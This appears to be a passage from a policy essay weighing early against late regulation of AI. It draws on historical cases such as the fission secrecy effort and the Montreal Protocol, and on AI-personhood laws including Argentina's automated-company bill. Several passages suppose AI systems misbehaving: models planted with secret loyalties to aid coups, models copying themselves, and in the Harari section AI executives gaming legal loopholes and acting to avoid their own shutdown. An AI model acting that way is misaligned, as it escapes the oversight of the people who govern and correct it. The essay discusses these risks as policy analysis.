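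- Lost credibility. If a threat has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, people who warn about it will look foolish 99 times out of 100. Cotton-Barratt adds that hindsight makes this worse, because by then the probability will seem to have been zero all along. Earlier false alarms about other technologies have left some people less willing to listen.
- Diverted attention. A legislature that spends a session on superintelligence has less time for errors in the software that police and welfare offices use today. Whether the public's concern is limited in the same way is a separate question, which researchers can test by experiment.

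These costs vary with the kind of early action. Research can focus on the wrong problem, but it doesn't make small firms pay for audits or delay products. Binding restrictions can incur all six costs. Acting late has similar costs, because a legislature that writes rules in the weeks after a disaster also targets them poorly, and large companies are well placed to help draft them.

### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

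The precautionary principle is, roughly, the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A company that wanted to release a powerful AI agent would have to show that the agent was safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. Applied strictly, it would both require Bostrom's "freedom tag" to prevent mass murder and ban it to prevent tyranny.

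Defenders of precaution usually argue for a narrower principle. An article in Lawfare argues that when nobody can quantify the risk of a catastrophe, policymakers may use the "maximin" rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It presents AI as a prime case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to realistic threats, and only when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people would give up little by avoiding it.

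Gardiner's conditions make the rule much more sensible, but they exclude many of the measures in dispute. Pausing all advanced AI, for example, would mean giving up a great deal, possibly including new medicines. The rule also offers no way to choose between two options that both risk a permanent loss of liberty, such as leaving AI agents unmonitored and giving one agency the power to monitor everyone. It works best for measures whose own worst case is relatively mild. For instance, dividing command over military AI among several people might slow a response in war, which is serious but much less so than an irreversible coup.

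Precaution is therefore more useful for choosing among measures than for deciding whether a threat deserves any response at all.

### Tiny probabilities and overpopulation on Mars

Multiplying probabilities by harms can justify almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough. In the worked example, acting now is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 3.75 percent. If the probability is only one in a million, acting now is still better once the harm exceeds 3.75 million units. Anyone who wants to act now can therefore defend doing so by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, and by strict multiplication you should hand it over.

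Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Nobody can tell whether a new kind of catastrophe has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion, yet the first would justify spending a thousand times as much as the second. The chance that a measure to prevent the catastrophe will itself cause a disaster may be just as large.

This is a good objection to arguments that depend on astronomical stakes, but it has much less force against a threat with a 5 percent chance of happening. People insure their houses against fires, which are far less likely than that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also justify spending to prevent fairly unlikely catastrophes. American agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. In a country of 330 million people, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in 10,000 saves 33,000 lives on average, which is worth $330 billion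 by that standard. No agency has a comparable figure for the loss of free speech or the vote, so the calculation is harder for threats to liberty.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and overcrowd it, but nobody had set foot there yet, so he saw no way to work productively on the problem. He also thought talk of evil superintelligence distracted from AI's effect on jobs.

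Ng's comparison combines the claim that the danger is distant with the claim that nothing useful can be done about it yet. The second claim, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness, was reasonable in 2015 for many detailed technical questions. It is less convincing now that AI agents exist and researchers can test how they respond to illegal orders. Mars is also a case where waiting is unusually safe. A settlement would grow slowly and in plain view, and people could build more housing or send fewer settlers, so *q* would be close to 1. Someone could accept that a dangerous AI system is as distant as a crowded Mars and still think it deserves earlier attention, because it might give less warning and be harder to correct.

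### Resilience, and how much evidence policy needs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore recommend resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, including unforeseen ones.

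They also argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands reduces resilience. If three companies provide every model, one flaw or one corrupt executive can affect everyone. This is close to Buterin's argument for decentralised defence, though they are more sceptical of the danger than he is.

Resilience is useful whether or not the threat is real. A court with enough staff to hear appeals against automated decisions will also hear other cases faster. But resilience depends on society still being able to respond after the first blow. That is usually possible when a welfare system is flawed, but it may not be after a coup, because the people who take power can dismiss the judges. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change also supports their conclusion more strongly for gradual disempowerment than for a small group with early access to a very capable system.

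Other researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before regulation. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want policy to rest on evidence and to generate it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness from developers, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Governments would then have better grounds for deciding on stricter rules.

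Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating can become an excuse for delay, as it did for the tobacco industry. AI companies control much of the information about their own systems, so a rule of "no regulation without evidence" rewards companies that collect or disclose little. Evidence is also easier to gather about harms that have already happened than about new ones. The paper lists 15 policies that would help governments learn more, such as registering developers and requiring them to document their systems.

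The two papers differ more in emphasis than in what they want governments to do next, since both favour rules that produce information. Their disagreement about what to do if that information stays ambiguous is harder to resolve. A gradual loss of political influence may never produce a single piece of decisive evidence, because every step will have another plausible explanation. On this point Casper and his co-authors have the better argument. But their worry about delay doesn't show which restriction would be right, and rules are most likely to restrict the wrong thing when the threat is vague.

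Winter and Bullock (2026) base a strategy on the same idea in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well. They suggest reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of advanced models, channels for sharing information with allies, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. Bullock (2026) contrasts this strategy with "permissionless innovation", under which governments would mostly enforce existing laws, and with precautionary rules that hold back models until developers prove them safe.

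This fits the worked example well, since preparation raises *q* at little cost. Winter and Bullock say that the burden on AI companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems too optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release or expose trade secrets. They also argue that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost any government action that improves the odds even slightly is worth its cost. That argument would justify nearly any expense, and it has the same problem as arguments from tiny probabilities.

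The strategy's main risk to civil liberties is that the agency could misuse its power. It would have flexible powers, secret information about AI companies and the ability to act fast, and its next director may not share its founders' aims. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the agency collect information about developers but not about their users, and by requiring a vote before the agency uses any power to restrict. The vote would take time, so it would slightly lower *q*.

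### Promises with a trigger

A trigger commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated warning sign appears. A company might promise to stop training a model that can copy itself onto outside computers, and a legislature might decide that a licensing rule takes effect once AI agents handle a certain share of welfare decisions. The measure burdens nobody unless the sign appears. People can also debate the response before they know who will lose by it, and then act without repeating the debate.

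The case for waiting depends heavily on how reliable the sign is. Suppose it appears in 90 percent of cases where the threat is real and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. If the threat has a 5 percent chance of being real, the sign appears 14 percent of the time, and about two out of three alarms are false. In the worked example, following the sign costs 5.42 − 3.6*q*, which is better than acting now only if *q* exceeds 0.39, compared with 0.29 under perfect knowledge. For the 20 percent threat, the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.96, so a trigger is rarely good enough to justify waiting.

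The person who made the promise also has to keep it when the sign appears, which is when keeping it is hardest. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted the best-known commitment of this kind in 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

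There is a reasonable argument for the change. Suppose five companies are equally likely to cause a disaster. If one pauses, it removes at most a fifth of the risk but takes all the losses from pausing. If its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, the total risk could rise. A promise to pause only when the company is well ahead avoids that.

But it also removes the promise where it matters most. Companies are most likely to cut corners when none has a clear lead, and that is when the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic also wrote the original promise and could change it without anyone else's consent. One case can't show that voluntary triggers always fail, but this one does show that outsiders shouldn't rely on a trigger that its author can withdraw. Anyone who assumed a high *q* because of such promises should now lower it.

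A trigger written into law would be harder to escape. It could bind every developer at once, which would remove most of the disadvantage of pausing first, at least within one country. An independent body would decide whether the sign had appeared, and the measure would end after a fixed period unless the legislature renewed it. Governments can weaken such laws too, and they are least likely to enforce one against themselves. A court or an opposition party would therefore need the power to set off any trigger that restrains a government's own use of AI.

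A trigger for action works only if the threat gives a usable sign in advance. A legislature could build one around Drago and Laine's measure, the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies, because it changes slowly and appears in public accounts. But whoever planted a secret loyalty in a military model would want it to stay hidden until the day of the coup. A trigger would not help against that threat, so independent audits have to begin before the army buys the model.

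## Historical cases of early and late action

The case for waiting depends on *q*, the chance that late action still works. Nobody can measure *q* for AI, but past attempts to avert dangers give some idea of how often people recognise a danger in time, choose a suitable response, and drop that response if it proves unnecessary. In the table, lead time is the time between the action and the feared harm.

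| Case | Lead time | Evidence then | Could people undo the measure? | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–40 | About six years before the first bomb | Fission proven, a usable bomb only a guess | Easily at first, but secrecy became permanent | Small at the time, later limits on speech | Failed in 1939, largely worked in 1940 |
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Almost none | Speculative and disputed | Yes, and officials relaxed the rules | Months of delayed research | The danger proved close to nil |
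| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Decades before most of the harm | Strong theory and a measured ozone hole | Partly, since factories had to convert | Tens of billions of dollars | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Britain's Locomotive Act, 1865 | None for steam engines | Damaged roads and real accidents | Yes, but it took 31 years | Slower road transport, amount disputed | Held back light vehicles |
| Europe's halt on new modified crops, 1998–2004 | None, since American farmers already grew them | No proven harm to health, unclear effects on wildlife | On paper, but few crops followed | Lost harvests and research, amount disputed | Labelling rules, and no harm to health found |
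| Control of the English East India Company, 1773–1858 | None, since it had already conquered Bengal | Famine, corruption and near-bankruptcy | Yes, at each charter renewal | Small for Britain | The state gained control, Indians did not |

Only the fission and ozone cases had much lead time, so history says less about distant threats than a list of six suggests.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

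In 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. In this reaction, a neutron, a particle in an atom's core, hits an atom and makes it release more neutrons, which hit more atoms. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by warning of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted money.

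They had decent grounds for doubt. Nobody had discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's core, and the mechanisms Szilard had in mind would not have worked. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells the researcher Katja Grace that he thinks people in 1934 had no good reason to believe the idea was workable, and he calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. By mid-March Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University had found that a splitting uranium atom releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard wanted to keep this quiet. His group proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts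 privately. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority.

The pact needed everyone's cooperation, and it failed because Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused to join. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to those who broke it. An American press release had also wrongly reported that an American group had already announced his team's result. In April 1939 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

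A narrower plan worked a year later. As German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. By then, Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor because it absorbs almost no neutrons. German scientists got this wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

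Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's case study of Szilard, concludes more cautiously that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein also doubts the popular story that Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt started the American bomb programme. He traces the programme's acceleration to a 1941 British report.

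Szilard's early patent achieved little directly. Wellerstein thinks its main use was to keep Szilard interested in chain reactions, so that he understood the importance of fission at once. This supports Ord's view that early work helps mainly by building skills and setting direction.

The physicists who set up the secrecy thought it would be temporary, but control of it passed from the journals to civilian officials and then to the army, and it outlasted both the war and its original purpose. For about six months in 1979, the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. In the worked example, this lasting burden would belong in *m*, the extra burden of a measure that nobody can undo, although the threat in this case was real.

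### Asilomar and a danger that never appeared

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist raised concerns. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked researchers everywhere to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied.

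The conference met in California in February 1975. It ended the pause, recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and advised against a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

Admirers point out that scientists restrained their own work before anyone was hurt, then relaxed the rules as they learned more. Critics reply that there turned out to be almost no danger. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind. The historian Sheldon Krimsky makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

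Grace notes that experts still disagree about whether the fear was reasonable in 1975, and that a low probability of a very large catastrophe can justify precautions even if the catastrophe never comes. She also asks how much the precautions would have helped. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that destruction by about a month. Precautions that make accidents rarer are therefore much less useful against lock-in than against harms that people can recover from.

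Asilomar is a poor precedent for acting on distant threats, because the experiments were already possible. One organiser, David Baltimore, recalls that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Asilomar was also unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases of private actors restraining a technology, including Asilomar and Szilard's effort. Such efforts seem more likely when the field is small, the risk is conspicuous, journals and respected scientists help, and the government looks ready to step in. The AI industry is no longer small, and its leading companies can release models without a journal's approval.

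### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1977, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to roughly halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

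Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole, so the negotiators required regular scientific reviews and let members adjust the cuts without drafting a new treaty. Members tightened the cuts in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them an economic reason to join, whereas Szilard had no comparable way to put pressure on Joliot.

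Scientists now expect most of the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2040, and the part over Antarctica around 2066. NASA researchers have estimated that without controls, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Supporters of precaution treat the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can act before they have certainty. Sceptics answer that it was an easy case, since a handful of companies made most CFCs and the largest of them, DuPont, could profit from substitutes. Some of those substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the protocol's members agreed to phase them down too.

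People disagree about whether the CFC treaty was early action. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) lists CFCs among cases in which governments faced uncertainty or ignored clear warnings. The treaty was late measured from the first warning, which came 13 years before it, but early in that it came well before most of the damage. The delay was tolerable because ozone recovers, if slowly, once emissions stop.

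### The red flag and the modified crop

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required each to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which weighed several tons, broke up roads, frightened horses and occasionally exploded. It relaxed the walking rule in 1878 but didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896, about ten years after the first petrol cars appeared in Germany.

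Critics say the act crippled the British car industry before it began. French and German firms sold cars while British inventors could not legally test one at a useful speed, and the railways and the horse trade kept their customers. Defenders reply that the rules made sense for the machines of 1865 and that for about 20 of the act's 31 years there were no petrol cars to hold back. British carmaking also grew quickly after 1896. Steam carriages were also dangerous. In 1869 the scientist Mary Ward fell from one in Ireland and died under its wheels.

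Both readings are consistent with the same mistake by Parliament, which wrote rules for a heavy machine, applied them to any vehicle not powered by animals, and was slow to reconsider them when a lighter machine appeared. If the act had expired after ten years, Parliament would have had to reconsider it in 1875 and, if it had renewed the act for another ten, again in 1885, just as cars arrived.

From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, because several governments blocked approvals and demanded rules on labelling and tracing first. No statute required the halt. People had little trust in food regulators after the British government admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans.

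Critics point out that American farmers had grown GM crops since 1996 without proven harm to anyone who ate them. In 2010 a European Commission review of 25 years of research found the crops no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, though it did not decide whether the crops were safe. European policy also affected Zambia, which refused GM food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly over health fears and partly to protect its exports to Europe.

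Defenders say the governments wanted time and used it well. The labelling and tracing rules of 2003 let shoppers decide for themselves. Large British field trials found that the weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than those used with ordinary varieties, although GM maize fields had more than ordinary maize fields. The European Environment Agency's 2013 report, in a passage quoted by The Nature Institute, warns that weak risk standards for GM crops could lead to a repeat of the mistakes made with asbestos.

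The health argument for the halt now looks weak, though the argument from consumer choice has held up. But the halt had lasting effects. Since it ended, European farmers have grown hardly any GM crops except one type of maize that the EU had approved before the halt, and since 2015 each member government has been able to ban their cultivation. Researchers and seed companies had meanwhile moved much of their work elsewhere, and a pause can become permanent in practice when the people who would have reopened the question have left.

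### Companies with armies

Unlike carmakers and seed companies, which could not resist the state by force, the East India Company had its own army. Elizabeth I granted its charter on the last day of 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. As a legal person, it could own ships, sue and outlive all its members. Later charters let it coin money, run courts and wage war. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect taxes there in 1765. It kept collecting them when famine killed at least a million people in Bengal around 1770.

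Parliament stepped in mainly because the East India Company ran out of money. In return for a rescue loan, Parliament imposed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and council in Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, banned officials from taking gifts and made the directors show their correspondence to ministers. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, whose members could read the company's papers and overrule it on war, taxes and government. The company lost most of its monopoly in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. Its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over its rule the next year.

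Three controls worked fairly well. The company needed public money, so Parliament could set conditions. Its charter came up for renewal about every 20 years, and each time the company had to bargain for its privileges. The Board of Control could both read the company's records and give it orders, whereas the 1773 act had let ministers see the company's letters but given them little power to act on them.

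Other controls failed. The 1784 act declared that conquest was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, but the company went on to conquer most of India. Letters from India took about six months to reach London, so officials in London often learned of a war after it had begun. The House of Lords tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for seven years and acquitted him. Many members of Parliament owned company shares or had made fortunes in India.

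This history shows that a state can regain control of a private power even after that power has acquired an army and a territory. But doing so took 85 years from the first act, and Indians gained little from it. They had been unable to vote out the company's governor-general, and they could not vote out the Crown's viceroy either, so by Pettit's test they remained dominated. A law that brings a powerful AI system under government control could likewise leave the public as exposed as before.

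The Dutch East India Company, which also comes up in Argentina's debate about companies run by AI, had weaker supervision. Its charter of 1602 let it make treaties, build forts and wage war. The charter also required a public account after ten years, but the directors obtained an exemption. In 1621 the company's forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. Debt and war with Britain eventually ruined the company. The Dutch government took it over in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

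Both companies are evidence that something other than a natural person can govern millions of people and pursue its own interests against theirs. But the comparison with digital entities fails in several ways. The companies were made of people. Their directors lived within reach of the courts, and the English company lost its rule after its own soldiers turned on it, which obedient machines would not do. The companies also wanted profit, so a government could influence them through loans and monopolies, whereas an AI system with other goals might not care about either. And the English company took more than 150 years to become a territorial power. Even with that much time, Parliament faced the Collingridge dilemma, because the company was hard to restrain by the time the danger was plain. An AI system that can copy itself could leave far less time to act.

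AI regulators have one advantage over the Board of Control, which worked from letters that were months old. An inspector today could read an agent's records within minutes, if the law allowed it and the records were accurate.

### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* is the best-known attempt to learn from many cases at once. Its first volume, published in 2001, described 14 cases, all of them dangers that people had ignored for too long. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

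For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real. Four cases passed:

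- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For about twenty years it approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food.

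About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, ones where critics had looked at only one of several harms, and measures that would have created a new risk.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme shows the harm a false alarm can do. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, most experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer sign appeared, which was in effect a trigger commitment. Officials rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107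 reported cases of the disease, six of them fatal. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. But Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what people knew in early 1976.

They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers and that fear of them is misplaced. PreventionWeb goes further and treats the four cases in 88 as a sign that precaution is nearly always beneficial. The count supports neither conclusion. The 88 cases are alleged overreactions, not a sample of precautionary measures, so 4 in 88 does not mean that only 5 percent of precautions were mistaken. The count does show that many of the risks critics listed were real.

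The strict definition also lowers the number. In a piece published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objects that the agency treats GM crops as undecided and complains about the handling of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hansen and Tickner accept that the evidence shows no link between that vaccine and autism, but they leave the scare out of their count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though many frightened parents refused it. Their method therefore misses the harm from public scares that regulators don't act on.

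They also treat informal halts unevenly. They count the American reluctance to approve irradiated food as a false alarm, yet they say the halt in building American nuclear plants could be excluded partly because no formal rule imposed it. Their other reasons for excluding it include cost, waste and the possibility of serious accidents, but a critic who gave more weight to deaths from coal smoke might count the halt as a false alarm.

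Choosing different cases can reverse the conclusion. An opinion piece in The Gazette, written by a colleague of the forecaster Scott Armstrong, describes 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the warnings about global warming. They judged every one to be false, or so exaggerated that the remedy did more harm than the problem. They started from the view that the climate warning was itself mistaken, while the European Environment Agency started from roughly the opposite view in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). That report says its project illustrates the damage done by neglecting precaution, and only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

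Criticism also comes from the environmental side. Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, welcomes the report but objects that it studies each hazard in its own chapter. Threats can make each other worse, as the account of gradual disempowerment assumes, so the same objection applies to a table of six cases.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

Historians know Szilard's story because he turned out to be right. Most people who warned of an invention that never came left few records. Suppose experts issued 1,000 warnings and 50 were correct. If historians remember 40 of the correct ones and only 5 of the other 950, a collection of famous warnings will make the experts look right 89 percent of the time, although the true figure is 5 percent. Someone who collects only notorious scares will instead underestimate how often experts are right.

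Successful prevention is hard to recognize because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software before 1 January 2000, because many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Very little went wrong. Some people conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and point out that countries such as Italy, which prepared much less, also had few problems. Engineers reply that they had found and repaired serious faults, and that countries which did little themselves benefited from software that others had fixed.

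The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* adds that each choice helps and harms particular people and prevents benefits and harms that others might have received. Patients don't know whom to blame for a medicine that nobody developed, nor do citizens for a government that nobody overthrew. Past cases therefore show how measures fail better than they show how often early action is right. Legislators who restrict AI agents could make the next count of successes and failures more reliable by recording, before the rule takes effect, what they expect to happen without it and what evidence would persuade them to repeal it.

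## Laws, bills and court rulings

Legislatures have started to decide what AI agents may do and what legal status they can have. Most that have considered the question refuse to treat them as persons. But in 2026 Argentina's government proposed letting AI agents run companies without staff.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for "making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

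More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter. They thought the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. They also pointed out that a company has people who represent and direct it, which a robot would not. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament dropped the idea too, in a resolution stating that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU chose product liability instead. Under a 2024 directive that member states must apply from December 2026, people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer.

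The 2017 proposal for electronic persons was about who pays compensation, much like Solum's example of an insured AI trustee. But an electronic person with no money can't compensate anyone, so the insurer or the fund would have paid. A legislature can require a robot's owner to carry insurance without making the robot a person.

### American bans on personhood

Idaho was the first American state to deny AI legal personhood, with a 2022 law under which AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Under a 2024 Utah law, a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. North Dakota instead amended its general definition of "person" in 2023, so that the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". Tennessee has also used definitions, excluding algorithms, software and machines.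 A definition is weaker than a direct ban, because a later statute can define the same word differently for its own purposes.

Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, filed a similar bill, HB 3546, in early 2026. He says in SAN's news report *States rush to deny AI personhood* that he wants to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. The law professor Sital Kalantry gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, someone it injured might be unable to hold its manufacturer liable.

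The bans change little so far, because American courts already weren't granting AI personhood. Federal appeals courts refused to accept an AI system as an inventor in 2022 and as an author in 2025, since the patent and copyright statutes require a human. Denying that a machine is a person also doesn't make anyone else liable for what it does. Michael Froomkin, another law professor, told SAN that courts in some states don't know whether to treat a chatbot as a product or a service. Products and services have very different liability rules, so he thinks settling that question would help injured people more than the bans do.

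The larger gap is that a ban on personhood for software doesn't stop people from putting software in charge of a company. An AI-run company chartered in a permissive state could probably still do business in Idaho.

### Argentina's companies without staff

Argentina's bill uses this route openly. President Javier Milei's government sent it to Congress in late May 2026 as part of a 277-article replacement for the 1972 company law. Article 14, as quoted in *Ley de Sociedades*, a report on the Argentine news site MDZ, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company must put the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay for any damage its systems cause out of its own assets.

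The AI agent would not become a legal person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* stresses that the rights, duties and property would belong to the company. But computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing a board of directors made entirely of AI agents, so the distinction would matter little to people dealing with the company.

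The bill also creates a separate legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run largely as code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Press accounts often treat the two forms as one, although the original text kept humans far more involved in DAOs.

| | Automated company (Article 14) | DAO (Articles 258–265) |
|---|---|---|
| People required | None for ordinary operation | Human administrators, and a promoter who founds it |
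| Who pays for damage | The company, from its own assets | The company, plus an administrator who breaks the law or abuses their powers |
| Owners | Ordinary company rules | Members must identify themselves |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, emphasises the promoter, who has unlimited liability for obligations arising from the company's formation. This protects victims less than it seems to, because that liability ends once the company is properly registered, usually before an AI agent can do any harm in its name.

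An automated company with $10,000 could therefore do $50 million of damage and leave its victims with almost nothing, which is the judgment-proof problem described earlier. The bill's designers knew the usual remedies for this. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* traces the bill to a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. It proposed supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of people who would share liability, and an off-switch. The government adopted the new kind of company but left out those safeguards.

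Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who promoted the bill, defended it by telling senators that automated companies would keep all the obligations of a joint-stock company. Alejandro Ramírez, head of the companies registry, argued in testimony that a protocol programmed to obey the law will always obey it (quoted in Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades*, 2026). That is roughly true of a short, fixed program that pays dividends on a set date, provided it has no bugs, but not of an AI agent, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that current methods can't guarantee that an AI system will follow given rules in every situation.

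### Harari against Milei

Milei and Sturzenegger promoted the bill in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued against it in the same newspaper four days later. He granted that such companies might create enormous wealth, but called legal personhood a master key that would also let AI agents into the financial and political systems.

His main argument is that AI companies would be hard to deter. They would be very good at finding legal loopholes, and the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would not deter software. Unlike a human executive, an AI executive would have no life outside the company. In MDZ's *Un filósofo israelí cuestionó que Javier Milei le dé personalidad jurídica*, he adds that bankruptcy would amount to death for such an executive, so it might do anything to avoid it. He also warns of an "AI state", whose people would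 live under non-human corporations that are even harder to rebel against than human rulers.

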